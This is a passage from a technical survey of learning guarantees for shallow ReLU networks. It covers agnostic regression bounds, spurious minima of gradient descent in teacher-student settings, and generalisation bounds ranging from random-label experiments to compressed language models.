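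If opt = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 10⁻⁴ times a constant, and the ratio of the bound to opt grows as opt shrinks. Half-space learners lose accuracy here because they are designed for binary labels, where an adversary can change only a fraction opt of the labels. Under squared loss, the adversary can change every label a little.

Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, reduced the risk to O(opt) + ε, using about d/ε² examples. They minimise a convex function whose gradient at w is E[ReLU(w·x)x] − E[yx]. Under Gaussian inputs the first term is w/2, so the minimum is simply

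w = 2E[yx].

It is easy to check how well this does. Let w* be the weight vector of the best unit and e = g − ReLU(w*·x), so that e has squared norm A. Then w = w* + 2E[e(x)x]. The vector E[e(x)x] has length at most √A, so w is within 2√A of w*. The two units are therefore at most √2·√A apart in L2 distance, and the distance from g to the learned unit is at most (1 + √2)√A. The risk is at most

V + 5.83A,

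plus the error from using a finite sample. The noise variance has coefficient one because E[yx] depends on the labels only through their average at each input.

Other input distributions require the convex function. The theorem covers all log-concave distributions with mean zero and identity covariance, including the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a cube.

Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues also use an improper hypothesis to achieve risk at most (1 + η)opt + ε, where the factor 1 + η can be arbitrarily close to one. After finding w, they fit a linear function where w·x is well above zero, predict 0 where it is well below zero, and fit a polynomial of degree O(1/η³) in the band between. The running time contains d^(1/η³), so the exponent is 8 for η = 0.5 and 1,000 for η = 0.1.

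### A unit that is almost always off

These algorithms assume the unit has no constant term. With a large negative constant b, the unit max(0, w·x + b) is zero on nearly all inputs, so very small errors can hide it.

With one input dimension and b = −4, the unit is on for about one input in 32,000, and its mean square is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. Raising every label at x < 0 from 0 to 0.00025 adds a squared error of only 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 1% of the unit's mean square. But it changes the average of y times x from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to −6.8 × 10⁻⁵, which points in the wrong direction. This happens because the squared error grows with the square of the label change, while the correlation changes in direct proportion to it.

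The example follows Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*. They prove that no polynomial-time CSQ algorithm can achieve a constant factor for every b, and they give a non-CSQ algorithm that does. It tries a grid of values for b and the length of w. For each pair, it first estimates the direction of w with a version of filtered PCA that keeps only the examples with |y| ≥ 1/|b|. This filter removes small corruptions such as the one above. Gradient-like updates then improve the estimate, giving more weight to inputs far along the current direction. The output is a single ReLU unit with risk O(opt) + ε, so here the constant factor also multiplies the noise variance.

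Guo and Vijayaraghavan report that Zarifis and colleagues independently found another constant-factor algorithm. It covers a wider range of non-decreasing activation functions.

### Positive sums

For labels whose average is a positive network, Zheng's algorithm needs only polynomial time. His paper also has a theorem for arbitrary labels. The class is positive networks with k units, no constant terms and total output weight at most 1, and the learner needs a known bound on E y². In polynomial time, it returns a positive network with O(k log(1/ε)) units and risk at most

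V + C k³ log^(9/2)(2k/ε)·A + ε,

where C is an unspecified constant. The learner does not need to know V or A.

If A = 0, the middle term disappears and only noise remains. Otherwise, the guarantee is weak unless the labels come from something extremely close to a positive network. With C = 1, k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the factor is about 9 million, so A must be below about 10⁻⁹ to keep the middle term no larger than ε. That is an L2 distance of about 0.00003 between g and the best network. Even for k = 1, the factor is about 1,800, compared with 5.83 for the simple estimate above. These figures come from an upper bound on the worst case, and the algorithm may do much better on a particular problem.

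The factor comes from the bias in the moments. The algorithm uses moments up to an order proportional to t = log(2k/ε), compressing them one order at a time. Dividing by the Hermite coefficient multiplies the model error by about t^(5/4), adding up the errors of t steps contributes another factor of t, and compressing to k dimensions contributes √k. Units with output weights below about

γ = √k·t^(9/4)·√A

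are then impossible to distinguish from model error. There may be k such units, and leaving them out changes the network by up to kγ in L2 distance. The square of this is k³t^(9/2)A, as in the theorem.

Model error also limits how precisely the algorithm can estimate the directions of the heavier units. To refine a rough estimate w of a direction, the algorithm keeps mostly examples near the hyperplane w·x = 0 and rescales them so that they are Gaussian again, which moves directions close to w further apart. At scale ρ, only a fraction ρ of the examples remain, and the model error may be concentrated among them, so the squared error can grow by a factor of 1/ρ. The algorithm can therefore refine a unit with output weight a only down to a scale where aρ^(3/2) is about γ. For a = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, it has to stop at ρ = 0.01.

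Replacing the true unit, ReLU(u·x), with ReLU(w·x) would now give an L2 error of up to 0.0007, seven times γ. Zheng instead uses a function that equals u·x where w·x > 0 and zero elsewhere, so it switches on at the estimated hyperplane but has the slope of the true unit. This function differs from the true unit only in the thin wedges where u·x and w·x have opposite signs, and u·x is small there. The squared error is proportional to the cube of the angle between u and w, as in the earlier example of two merged units. At an angle of 0.1 it is 0.0002, compared with 0.005 for ReLU(w·x). In the example above, the L2 error falls to at most 0.0001, the same as γ.

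The prediction is linear in the unknown slopes, so finding them is a convex least-squares problem. The fitted function can jump at the estimated hyperplanes. The algorithm converts it to a positive ReLU network, and a penalty in the fit keeps the error from this conversion small. Units of different weights stop at different scales, so the algorithm keeps up to k directions from each of about log(1/ε) scales, which makes the output wider than the networks in the class. The learner repeats the procedure for a range of values of γ and picks the network that does best on fresh examples.

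The noise variance keeps coefficient one because every step uses the labels only in averages of y times a function of x. More noise therefore only increases the number of examples the learner needs.

### Sums with both signs

For general sums, the closest results concern multi-index models, which are functions of a few hidden directions. A ReLU network is one such function, and its number of directions K is the dimension of the span of its hidden vectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) give an agnostic algorithm for multi-index models with risk at most opt + τ + ε. The algorithm builds up a subspace in stages. At each stage, it divides the current subspace into small cubes and the labels into short intervals. For each pair of cube and interval, it looks for moments of x of degree at most m that differ from their Gaussian values, which reveal new directions to add to the subspace. When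 it finds no more, it predicts the average label in each cube.

The theorem assumes that these moments do not vanish under any corruption of the labels up to the size of opt, unless the directions found so far already predict the target to within squared error τ.

The algorithm runs in time d^O(m)·2^poly(K/ε), if the moments are not too small. With independent noise, the running time is exponential only in K. The label then does not depend on the irrelevant directions, so every direction the algorithm finds is relevant, up to sampling error. Corrupted labels can create false directions, as in the order-8 example, and each one that the algorithm keeps multiplies the number of cubes.

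For ReLU networks without constant terms, m = 2 is enough, but Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) state the resulting bound only for noise-free labels. The bound is d²·2^O(K³L²/ε²) examples, where L bounds the slope and ε bounds the squared error. With K = 3, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and the constant in the exponent's O(·) set to 1, the second factor has 813 digits.

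## What gradient descent is proved to do

The algorithms with the strongest guarantees estimate moments, search grids or solve least-squares problems. But people train networks with gradient descent, usually on the squared loss, and the theorems about it are fewer and narrower.

Most of these results use a teacher-student setting. The unknown network f is the "teacher", and gradient descent adjusts the weights of a second network, the "student", to match the teacher's labels. Many papers study the population loss, the average squared error over all Gaussian inputs, which amounts to having unlimited data. They often replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the step size goes to zero.

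Gradient descent can only converge to a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a global minimum, a saddle, or a spurious local minimum. At a saddle, the loss still falls in some direction. A spurious local minimum has a lower loss than every point near it but a higher loss than the global minimum. From a random start, gradient descent almost never converges to a saddle, but it cannot leave a spurious local minimum once it reaches one.

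### The squared loss as many tensor problems

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, wrote the population loss in terms of the Hermite moments. If the student has directions vⱼ and output weights a′ⱼ, its squared error is

Σ c_m² ‖Σ aᵢuᵢ^⊗m − Σ a′ⱼvⱼ^⊗m‖², with m running from 0 upwards.

Each term of the squared error is the loss for decomposing one moment tensor, so gradient descent searches for one set of directions that decomposes all the tensors at once.

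The coefficients make this hard because degrees 0, 1 and 2 do not always determine the directions. For example, when all the output weights are equal, two sets of perpendicular directions with the same span and sum give networks that match at these degrees. The networks first differ at degree 4, where c₄² is only 0.0066, compared with 0.25 at degree 1.

In experiments by Ge and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss failed to recover a ReLU teacher, even with perpendicular directions and fresh examples at every step. It succeeded when they kept only the terms of degree 2 and 4, but they could not prove that it always would. They therefore designed another objective for student vectors bⱼ:

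G = 2√6|c₄| Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} (uᵢ·bⱼ)²(uᵢ·b_l)² − (μ|c₄|/√6) Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·bⱼ)⁴ + λ Σⱼ (‖bⱼ‖² − 1)².

The sum over pairs j ≠ l penalises two student vectors for overlapping with the same hidden direction. With two perpendicular directions and output weights of 1, this sum is 2 if both student vectors equal u₁ and 0 if one equals u₁ and the other u₂. The fourth powers reward each student vector for lining up with a single direction, and the λ term keeps each vector's length near 1. The learner does not know the uᵢ, but it can estimate G and its gradient by averaging products of y and degree-4 polynomials in x.

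Ge and colleagues prove that every local minimum of G is global if the hidden directions are perpendicular, every output weight is positive, μ is small enough and λ is large enough. At these minima, the student vectors are the hidden directions, apart from order, sign and a slight change in length. Every saddle has a direction of clearly negative curvature, so stochastic gradient descent escapes the saddles and comes within ε of a minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. A regression then gives the output weights.

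If an output weight were negative, the pair sum could reward overlaps instead of penalising them. The fourth powers are also necessary, since without them spurious minima appeared once the largest output weight was more than twice the smallest. A version of the theorem covers any linearly independent hidden vectors, so it allows at most d units. The activation only needs a nonzero c₄, so ReLU qualifies. But the theorem is about tensor decomposition by gradient descent and does not apply to the loss people normally use.

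### Spurious minima of the ordinary loss

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the ordinary loss has spurious minima. Their teacher network has k perpendicular hidden weight vectors of length 1, and all output weights in both the teacher and the student are fixed at 1. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for every teacher with up to 20 hidden units and every student with k to 20 hidden units.

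A run on a computer stops only near a stationary point, so they needed a further argument to show that a true minimum was there. If the gradient at the stopping point has length g, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives is λ > 0, and B bounds the third derivatives, then moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

−gt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

When g is tiny, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside it. Safran and Shamir bounded g, λ and B with exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors, and found a minimum within 0.000002 of each point they certified. The loss at these points was too high for the minima to be global.

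With students of the same width as the teacher, they found such minima for every k from 6 to 20. None turned up for smaller k. Extra student units made them much rarer:

| Teacher units | Same width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% of runs | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

In the example for k = 6, five student units nearly match five teacher units, but the sixth points roughly away from the remaining teacher direction, u₁. As before, such a reversal changes only the linear part of the function. The other five units compensate by each having a component of 0.31 along u₁. The total along u₁ is then −0.60 + 5 × 0.31, or about 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1. Turning the sixth unit slightly towards u₁ would upset this balance and raise the loss.

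These minima harm weight recovery more than prediction. At k = 6, the student's squared error is about 0.05, which is 2.5% of the teacher's variance and corresponds to a relative L2 error of 8%. At k = 20, the average relative error is about 3%. Both errors meet a target of ε = 0.1, but neither more data nor longer training would bring them down to 1%.

### Why a few extra units help

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of the improvement by splitting a unit. Replacing a student vector w with two vectors, αw and (1 − α)w, leaves the function unchanged. Moving these vectors a distance η in opposite directions preserves their sum, but the two units together then output slightly more than the original one near the hyperplane w·x = 0. This extra output is the bump from the earlier example of two merged units.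 Where the student's predictions are too low, the bump reduces the loss by an amount proportional to η², while its own mean square is only of order η³. The split can therefore create a way to reduce the loss that the narrower student did not have.

Safran and colleagues prove that every spurious minimum of a student no wider than the teacher has at least one unit that can be split to turn the minimum into a saddle, provided that the lengths of the student's vectors add up to at most k. They could not prove that this condition always holds, but every minimum they found for k between 6 and 100 satisfied it. The theorem does not cover new minima that may appear in the wider network.

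Spurious minima do exist. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied symmetric families of minima for a teacher with k = d perpendicular vectors. In one family, all but one of the units follow the same pattern. This family has spurious minima for d ≥ 6 when the student is as wide as the teacher, and for d ≥ 8 when the student has one extra unit. These are also the smallest cases Safran and Shamir found. Adding a second extra unit turns all the spurious minima in this family into saddles. For a more symmetric family, one extra unit is enough to do this.

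Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sort the minima by how many student units point away from their teacher vectors. Each count has its own loss level, which they calculate by assuming a block-symmetric pattern of weights. In 10,000 simulated runs with 17 teacher units, the final losses clustered at these levels when the student had 17 or 18 units. With 19, nearly all the runs ended with a loss close to zero. However, they also find that minima with more of these reversed units can remain when student units are added, so two extra units may not be enough for every width.

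Extra units work better in experiments, but they also make gradient descent harder to analyse because a common method of proof no longer applies. When the widths are equal, the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum, so gradient descent converges if it starts close enough. Safran and colleagues show that with even one extra unit, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a typical global minimum.

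### A convergence theorem for many units

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove convergence from a random start for a large number of units. They train both layers together by online gradient descent, which uses a fresh example at every step. The teacher has perpendicular directions and non-negative output weights whose squares sum to 1, and k may grow as a small power of d. The student needs only about k log k units.

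These results do not cover ReLU. They require an even activation whose information exponent q, the lowest positive degree in its Hermite expansion, is above 2. ReLU is not even, and its degree-1 term gives it q = 1. Removing that term leaves |t|/2, which is even but has q = 2, so it does not qualify either. The simplest activation that qualifies is the Hermite polynomial h₄.

The number of examples needed to learn every unit is

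d^(q−1) · poly(k) / a_min²,

where a_min is the smallest output weight. For h₄ and d = 100, the first factor is a million. Each example is used for one step, so this is also the number of steps. Earlier analyses of similar training required time exponential in the ratio of the largest to the smallest output weight.

To see the order in which the student learns the units, let s be the squared cosine between a student unit and a teacher direction with output weight a. For h₄ and small s, gradient flow gives

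ds/dt ≈ 8as², so s(t) ≈ 1/(1/s₀ − 8at),

where s₀ is the starting value, typically about 1/d. If s₀ = 0.01, then s is only 0.02 halfway to the critical time 1/(8as₀), and 0.1 after 90% of it. It then rises quickly to nearly 1, and the student unit grows to the right size.

The teacher direction and student unit with the largest product as₀ therefore match first. Their contribution to the error disappears, and the remaining pair with the largest product matches next. A teacher unit with half the output weight of another usually takes twice as long to match, but it can match first if a student unit starts with more than twice the squared cosine with it that the other teacher unit's closest student has.

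Although the student learns each unit abruptly, the total error can fall smoothly. If the teacher's p-th output weight is proportional to p^(−β) with β > 1/2, the student learns the p-th unit after a time proportional to p^β, up to logarithmic factors. For a wide enough student, the squared error then falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β), or t^(−0.75) for β = 0.8. Ren and colleagues saw roughly the predicted relation between error and computation in a simulation with 1,024 teacher units.

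### ReLU units that are not perpendicular

Early in training, the degree-1 term of a ReLU pulls every student unit towards the same average direction. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* for a teacher with two units at any angle α up to 90 degrees. The student also has two units, and all output weights are 1.

They prove that every stationary point at which both student vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle. For these angles, this settles a conjecture that Tian made in 2017. They also prove that gradient flow on the population loss reaches the teacher's weights from almost every starting point.

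From a small start, both student vectors first turn towards the bisector of the teacher's directions and grow until they come close to a saddle where they are equal. For the teacher ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the squared error at this saddle is 0.177, slightly below the 0.18 of the best linear prediction. The student vectors then separate, and each goes to one of the teacher's directions. Near the saddle, a difference between them along u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the teacher's directions, grows exponentially at the rate

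2 sin(α/2)/(πr),

where r is the length of each student vector at the saddle. Differences perpendicular to both teacher directions grow half as fast, and a difference along the bisector does not grow. For suitable small starts, which random initialisation produces with constant probability, the time to leave the saddle grows only with the logarithm of d.

The rate is about 0.60 at 90 degrees but only 0.03 at α = 0.1 radians, so gradient flow needs much longer to separate two nearly parallel units. Separating them improves the predictions little, since one merged unit already predicts to within half a percent in the earlier example.

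Li and colleagues (2026) prove their theorem for the population loss, so they do not give the number of examples needed. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a two-unit ReLU network, using the same finite sample at every step, converges from a small random start. The target is a linear function, which the network can represent because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

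Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, consider unlimited Gaussian data and a student whose output weights are always optimal for its current directions. They find that even with two units, there are spurious minima when the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, but none when they have the same sign. At the spurious minima, both student units line up with the same teacher unit. More starting points lead to these minima when the teacher's directions are closer together.

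In experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues with finite data and constant terms, positive output weights did not guarantee success. Teacher networks with all-positive output weights and directions inside a narrow cone were the hardest to learn, and those with mixed signs and widely spread directions were the easiest. These groups also differed in their constant terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the signs. Training the output weights faster or the constant terms more slowly could raise the success rate.

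### Guarantees for weights and for predictions

The main convergence theorems above all work by recovering the teacher's directions, and good predictions follow from that:

| Result | Training method | Assumptions on the target | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | stochastic gradient descent on G | linearly independent hidden vectors, positive output weights; ReLU allowed | polynomial number of examples |
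| Ren and colleagues | online gradient descent on squared loss | perpendicular directions, non-negative output weights; ReLU excluded | polynomial number of examples |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | gradient flow on squared loss | two ReLU units at most 90 degrees apart, output weights of 1 | unlimited |
| *When Both Layers Learn* | gradient descent on squared loss | linear function | finite sample, reused |

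Theorems that guarantee only good predictions make weaker assumptions about the hidden directions but give weaker bounds. The result of Vempala and Wilmes, mentioned in the section on positive weights, assumes nothing about the angles between units, but its running time is exponential in 1/ε. Safran and colleagues also discuss a 2020 theorem by Li, Ma and Zhang for student networks with more units than the teacher. It guarantees a loss of about 1/d but gives no way to reduce it further for a given d. Its proof relies on the symmetry of the teacher.

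## What the guarantees say about practical networks

People who use neural networks mostly care about how one trained network performs on one kind of data, but the theorems in the earlier sections are about something else. Learnability theorems, generalisation bounds and measured test errors are different results, and none of them implies the others. A learnability theorem guarantees that some algorithm succeeds on every target in a class. A generalisation bound guarantees that a trained network's error on new data is close to its training error. A measured test error is the error of one trained network on examples that played no part in its training.

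### A theorem, a bound and a measurement

Gradient descent can fail on networks that another algorithm provably learns. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) learns every positive network in polynomial time, including a target with 18 ReLU units, perpendicular directions and output weights of 1. But when Safran and Shamir trained 18-unit students on this target by gradient descent, 90% of the runs ended at spurious local minima. Training minimised the average error over all Gaussian inputs, so training error and test error were the same, and both stayed too high in those runs.

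A generalisation bound limits the gap between a classifier's training error and its error on new data, but both errors can still be high. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each set divided equally among ten classes. A classifier that always answers "cat" is therefore wrong on 90% of the images in both sets. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, guarantees with 95% confidence that the training error of such a fixed rule is within 0.6 percentage points of its error on new images. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish "estimation error", how much worse a learner does than the best model in its class, from "approximation error", the error of that best model. Classical theory controls only the estimation error.

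A measured test error applies to one network and one source of data. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image classifier, labels 85.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, its accuracy on new images from the same source is probably within 1.4 percentage points of that figure. The same training may not work for another target. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same network on random labels, and its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing.

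### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random class and left the images, networks and training settings unchanged. There was then nothing to learn, but the networks fitted the training labels anyway:

| Network and data | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
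| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, so guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. Training took only a small constant factor longer on random labels than on true ones.

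The network with one hidden layer is a ReLU network like those in the earlier sections, except that it has constant terms and ten outputs. It has 1.2 million weights, or about 24 for every training image. The counting argument in the first section gives a useful bound only when there are more examples than weights, so it gives none here.

Other classical bounds fail too. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best network in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. If the class can fit every labelling of the sample, this measure reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is trivial. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes. It is the same for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why a network generalises from true labels but not from random ones.

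Zhang and colleagues also proved that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. Every hidden unit uses the same direction, chosen so that all the inputs have different projections onto it. The inputs are sorted by projection, and the constant terms make each unit switch on just before the next input. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be found one at a time. For example, with projections 1, 2 and 3, switch-on points 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, −1 and 1, the output weights are 2, −8 and 16.

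Capacity alone therefore does not explain why these networks generalise on true labels. Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay that discourage overfitting, does not explain it either. The networks in the table were trained without it, and Inception V3 still fitted 88% of the random ImageNet labels when Zhang and colleagues used weight decay.

Perhaps gradient descent tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. For linear models, stochastic gradient descent started at zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. But a smaller norm does not always mean a smaller error. Zhang and colleagues cut the test error of such a model on the MNIST handwritten digits from 1.2% to 0.6% by preprocessing the images, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind lack a crucial theorem. Classical theory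 proves that a learner with a simple class of models generalises, whereas the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an individual model without a proof that this helps.

Training in the experiment also converged on random labels, so a convergence proof may reveal nothing about generalisation, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. Most of the convergence theorems in the previous section avoid this problem because they assume fresh examples at every step or unlimited data. Under either assumption, a falling training loss means a falling error on new inputs.

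### Recent bounds for language models

Some newer bounds depend on the description length of one trained network instead of the size of the whole class. Suppose we choose a code before seeing the data, and the trained network takes C bits to describe in that code. Only about 2^C networks have descriptions that short, so C plays the same role as the logarithm of the number of candidates in the grid search. The generalisation gap is then at most of order √(C/m) for m examples.

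A bound is "non-vacuous" if it guarantees better performance than guessing. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained one in 2017 for a three-layer network with randomised weights on MNIST. Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for large language models in 2024, but these apply to compressed models, such as a version of Llama 2 with two bits per weight, and may not hold for the originals.

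Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a language model with four billion weights that receives further training on tasks with checkable answers. Their code describes only the change from the original model, so the original weights add nothing to C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on new prompts is at least the training accuracy minus

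(1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)],

where m is the number of training prompts and n is the number of answers that the model generates for each.

Their mathematics data has 456,285 prompts. With n = 64 and δ = 0.05, a change of 5,000 bits would give a penalty of about 7 percentage points, and a change of a million bits would give 98 points. Zhu and colleagues therefore need extreme compression. They train a "teacher" model with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting far fewer numbers, and round those numbers to five levels. On average, the student's change compresses to about 1/15,000 the size of the teacher's.

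In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The bounds are fairly tight, but they apply to the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Ordinary LoRA training gave vacuous bounds. The guarantees also hold only for new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Nobody has shown that such strong compression works for much larger models.

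A held-out test set would give a tighter guarantee with less effort. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,096 unused prompts are enough to bound the accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, without any compression. The compression bound adds a partial explanation by showing that a very short description can capture most of the improvement from training. It doesn't explain why the original model was so capable, or why training finds a change that compresses well.

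Bounds on predicting text can be much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures error in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the bound is 14.84 bits, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens. Random guessing among all of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens gives 15.62 bits. The measured error is 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 165 tokens. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits and the measured error is 6.43. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

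Even a prompt can take too many bits to describe for the guarantee to be useful. If all prompts are equally likely, a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 74 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses codes that give shorter descriptions to prompts that seem more plausible in advance.

None of these bounds requires Gaussian inputs or a target from a known class. However, they apply only after training and do not guarantee that training will find a good network.

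### The assumptions compared with practice

**Gaussian inputs.** Daniely and Vardi's hardness result for random weights showed that some assumption about the inputs is necessary. Gaussian inputs with mean zero can be correlated, because a linear change of coordinates makes them standard and every ReLU unit remains a ReLU unit. If the mean is μ instead, centring the inputs adds a constant term w·μ to each unit, which the October 2026 algorithms do not allow. Raw pixel values, for example, do not have mean zero because they are never negative.

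Non-Gaussian inputs can also cause a moment method to give wrong results. Suppose that every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is y = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2). With Gaussian inputs, the average of y(xxᵀ − I) would have a single nonzero eigenvalue, 0.40, with the hidden direction as its eigenvector. With ±1 inputs, the diagonal is zero because xᵢ² = 1, and the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.35 and −0.35. The eigenvector for −0.35 is perpendicular to the hidden direction, so the method could wrongly identify it as a second unit with a negative weight.

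Images also occupy only a small part of their input space. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that MNIST images lie near a surface of about 14 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, and CIFAR-10 images near one of about 35 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

The existing guarantees depend heavily on the assumption that the target is inside the class. Zheng's bound for arbitrary labels is useful only when the average label is extremely close to a positive network, though the algorithm may tolerate a larger gap. We usually don't know how closely a small ReLU network can match real labels. The one-hidden-layer network's 50.51% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't settle this, because it reflects both approximation error and estimation error.

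The October 2026 algorithms need only an upper bound on the target's number of units, but they use more resources as that bound grows. Extra units helped gradient descent in Safran and Shamir's experiments by removing most of the spurious minima, but they were not enough for it to learn the hard targets of Goel and colleagues.

The restriction to one hidden layer matters for the theory because, under cryptographic assumptions, learning networks with two hidden layers is hard even without noise. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, going from one hidden layer to three raised test accuracy by less than two percentage points, while the small Inception network scored 35 points higher than the one-hidden-layer network. Inception differs in several ways, including its use of convolutions, so depth is probably not the main reason for its advantage.

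**Squared loss.** People usually train classifiers on a logarithmic loss and judge them by their error rate. A squared-error guarantee still gives some information about the error rate. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 and h estimates the probability of a 1 with L2 error ε. Predicting 1 whenever h(x) is at least ½ then gives an error rate at most 2ε above that of the best possible classifier, or 20 percentage points for ε = 0.1. However, doubling the input to a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output. Unless the output is zero everywhere, it falls outside the range 0 to 1 for some inputs, so the network cannot exactly represent a probability for all Gaussian inputs.

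The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) differs greatly from ordinary training. It first contracts high-order moments with random complex vectors to get rough candidate directions. It then repeatedly refines these by selecting and rescaling examples, as Zheng's algorithm does, and discards poor or duplicate candidates. Finally, it fits the output weights by least squares. The refinement relies on the inputs being Gaussian, and its success does not show that gradient descent would find the same directions.

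A polynomial number of examples can still be impractically large. The final least-squares step of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) uses on the order of k¹⁰/ε² examples, where ε bounds the squared error. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁴, apart from a constant factor. Fitting ten coefficients normally takes far fewer, so the analysis is probably loose. The bound for the whole algorithm also includes the sixth power of the length of the candidate list. These exponents come from upper bounds, so they do not show that so many examples are necessary.

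### What hardness results imply

A hardness theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every target in a class. It does not imply that most targets, or the ones people care about, are hard. The hard networks in the earlier sections have units that cancel almost perfectly or combine into a rapidly oscillating wave. If training succeeds on photographs, the natural conclusion is that labelling them is a different kind of problem from learning those networks. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with the dimension, so they do not determine how hard a network with 784 inputs is to learn.

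Hardness results rule out some explanations of why training succeeds. It cannot succeed only because the target is a small ReLU network, since some small ReLU networks are hard to learn under the assumptions of those theorems. Assuming that the weights also look random is still not enough if the inputs can be arbitrary. A successful explanation must use some further property of the weights or the data.

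Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method can generalise on arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore exploit regularities shared by the datasets on which it works. The candidates they suggest are the similar power-law spectra of images and sounds, the power-law word frequencies of many languages, and the hierarchical structure of images and text. Nobody has yet turned these regularities into an assumption that makes general ReLU networks provably easy to learn.

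### Two views of the Gaussian teacher model

Simon and colleagues argue that simple models can suggest mechanisms to look for in real networks. They compare these models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to understand more complicated atoms. In one example, a student network with 200 ReLU units learns from a teacher network with three. The student's hidden vectors grow and gather around the teacher's directions if its output is multiplied by a small number, but barely move if the number is large, although the loss still falls. They report the same contrast between "rich" and "lazy" training in much larger networks.

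They acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of what happens in training, and that no general framework connects them. They also prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case guarantees. Their argument therefore supports the study of gradient descent on Gaussian data more than it supports the October 2026 theorems, whose algorithms do not model ordinary training.

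Goldt and colleagues object that independent Gaussian inputs leave out the structure of real data. They propose a "hidden manifold model", in which a small number of Gaussian variables determine all the inputs through a nonlinear function. A two-layer teacher network computes the label from those hidden variables rather than directly from the inputs. They derived equations for how a two-layer student learns in this model, and found that its error grows with the number of hidden variables. In their experiments, students learned simple functions before complex ones, both in this model and on real image data.

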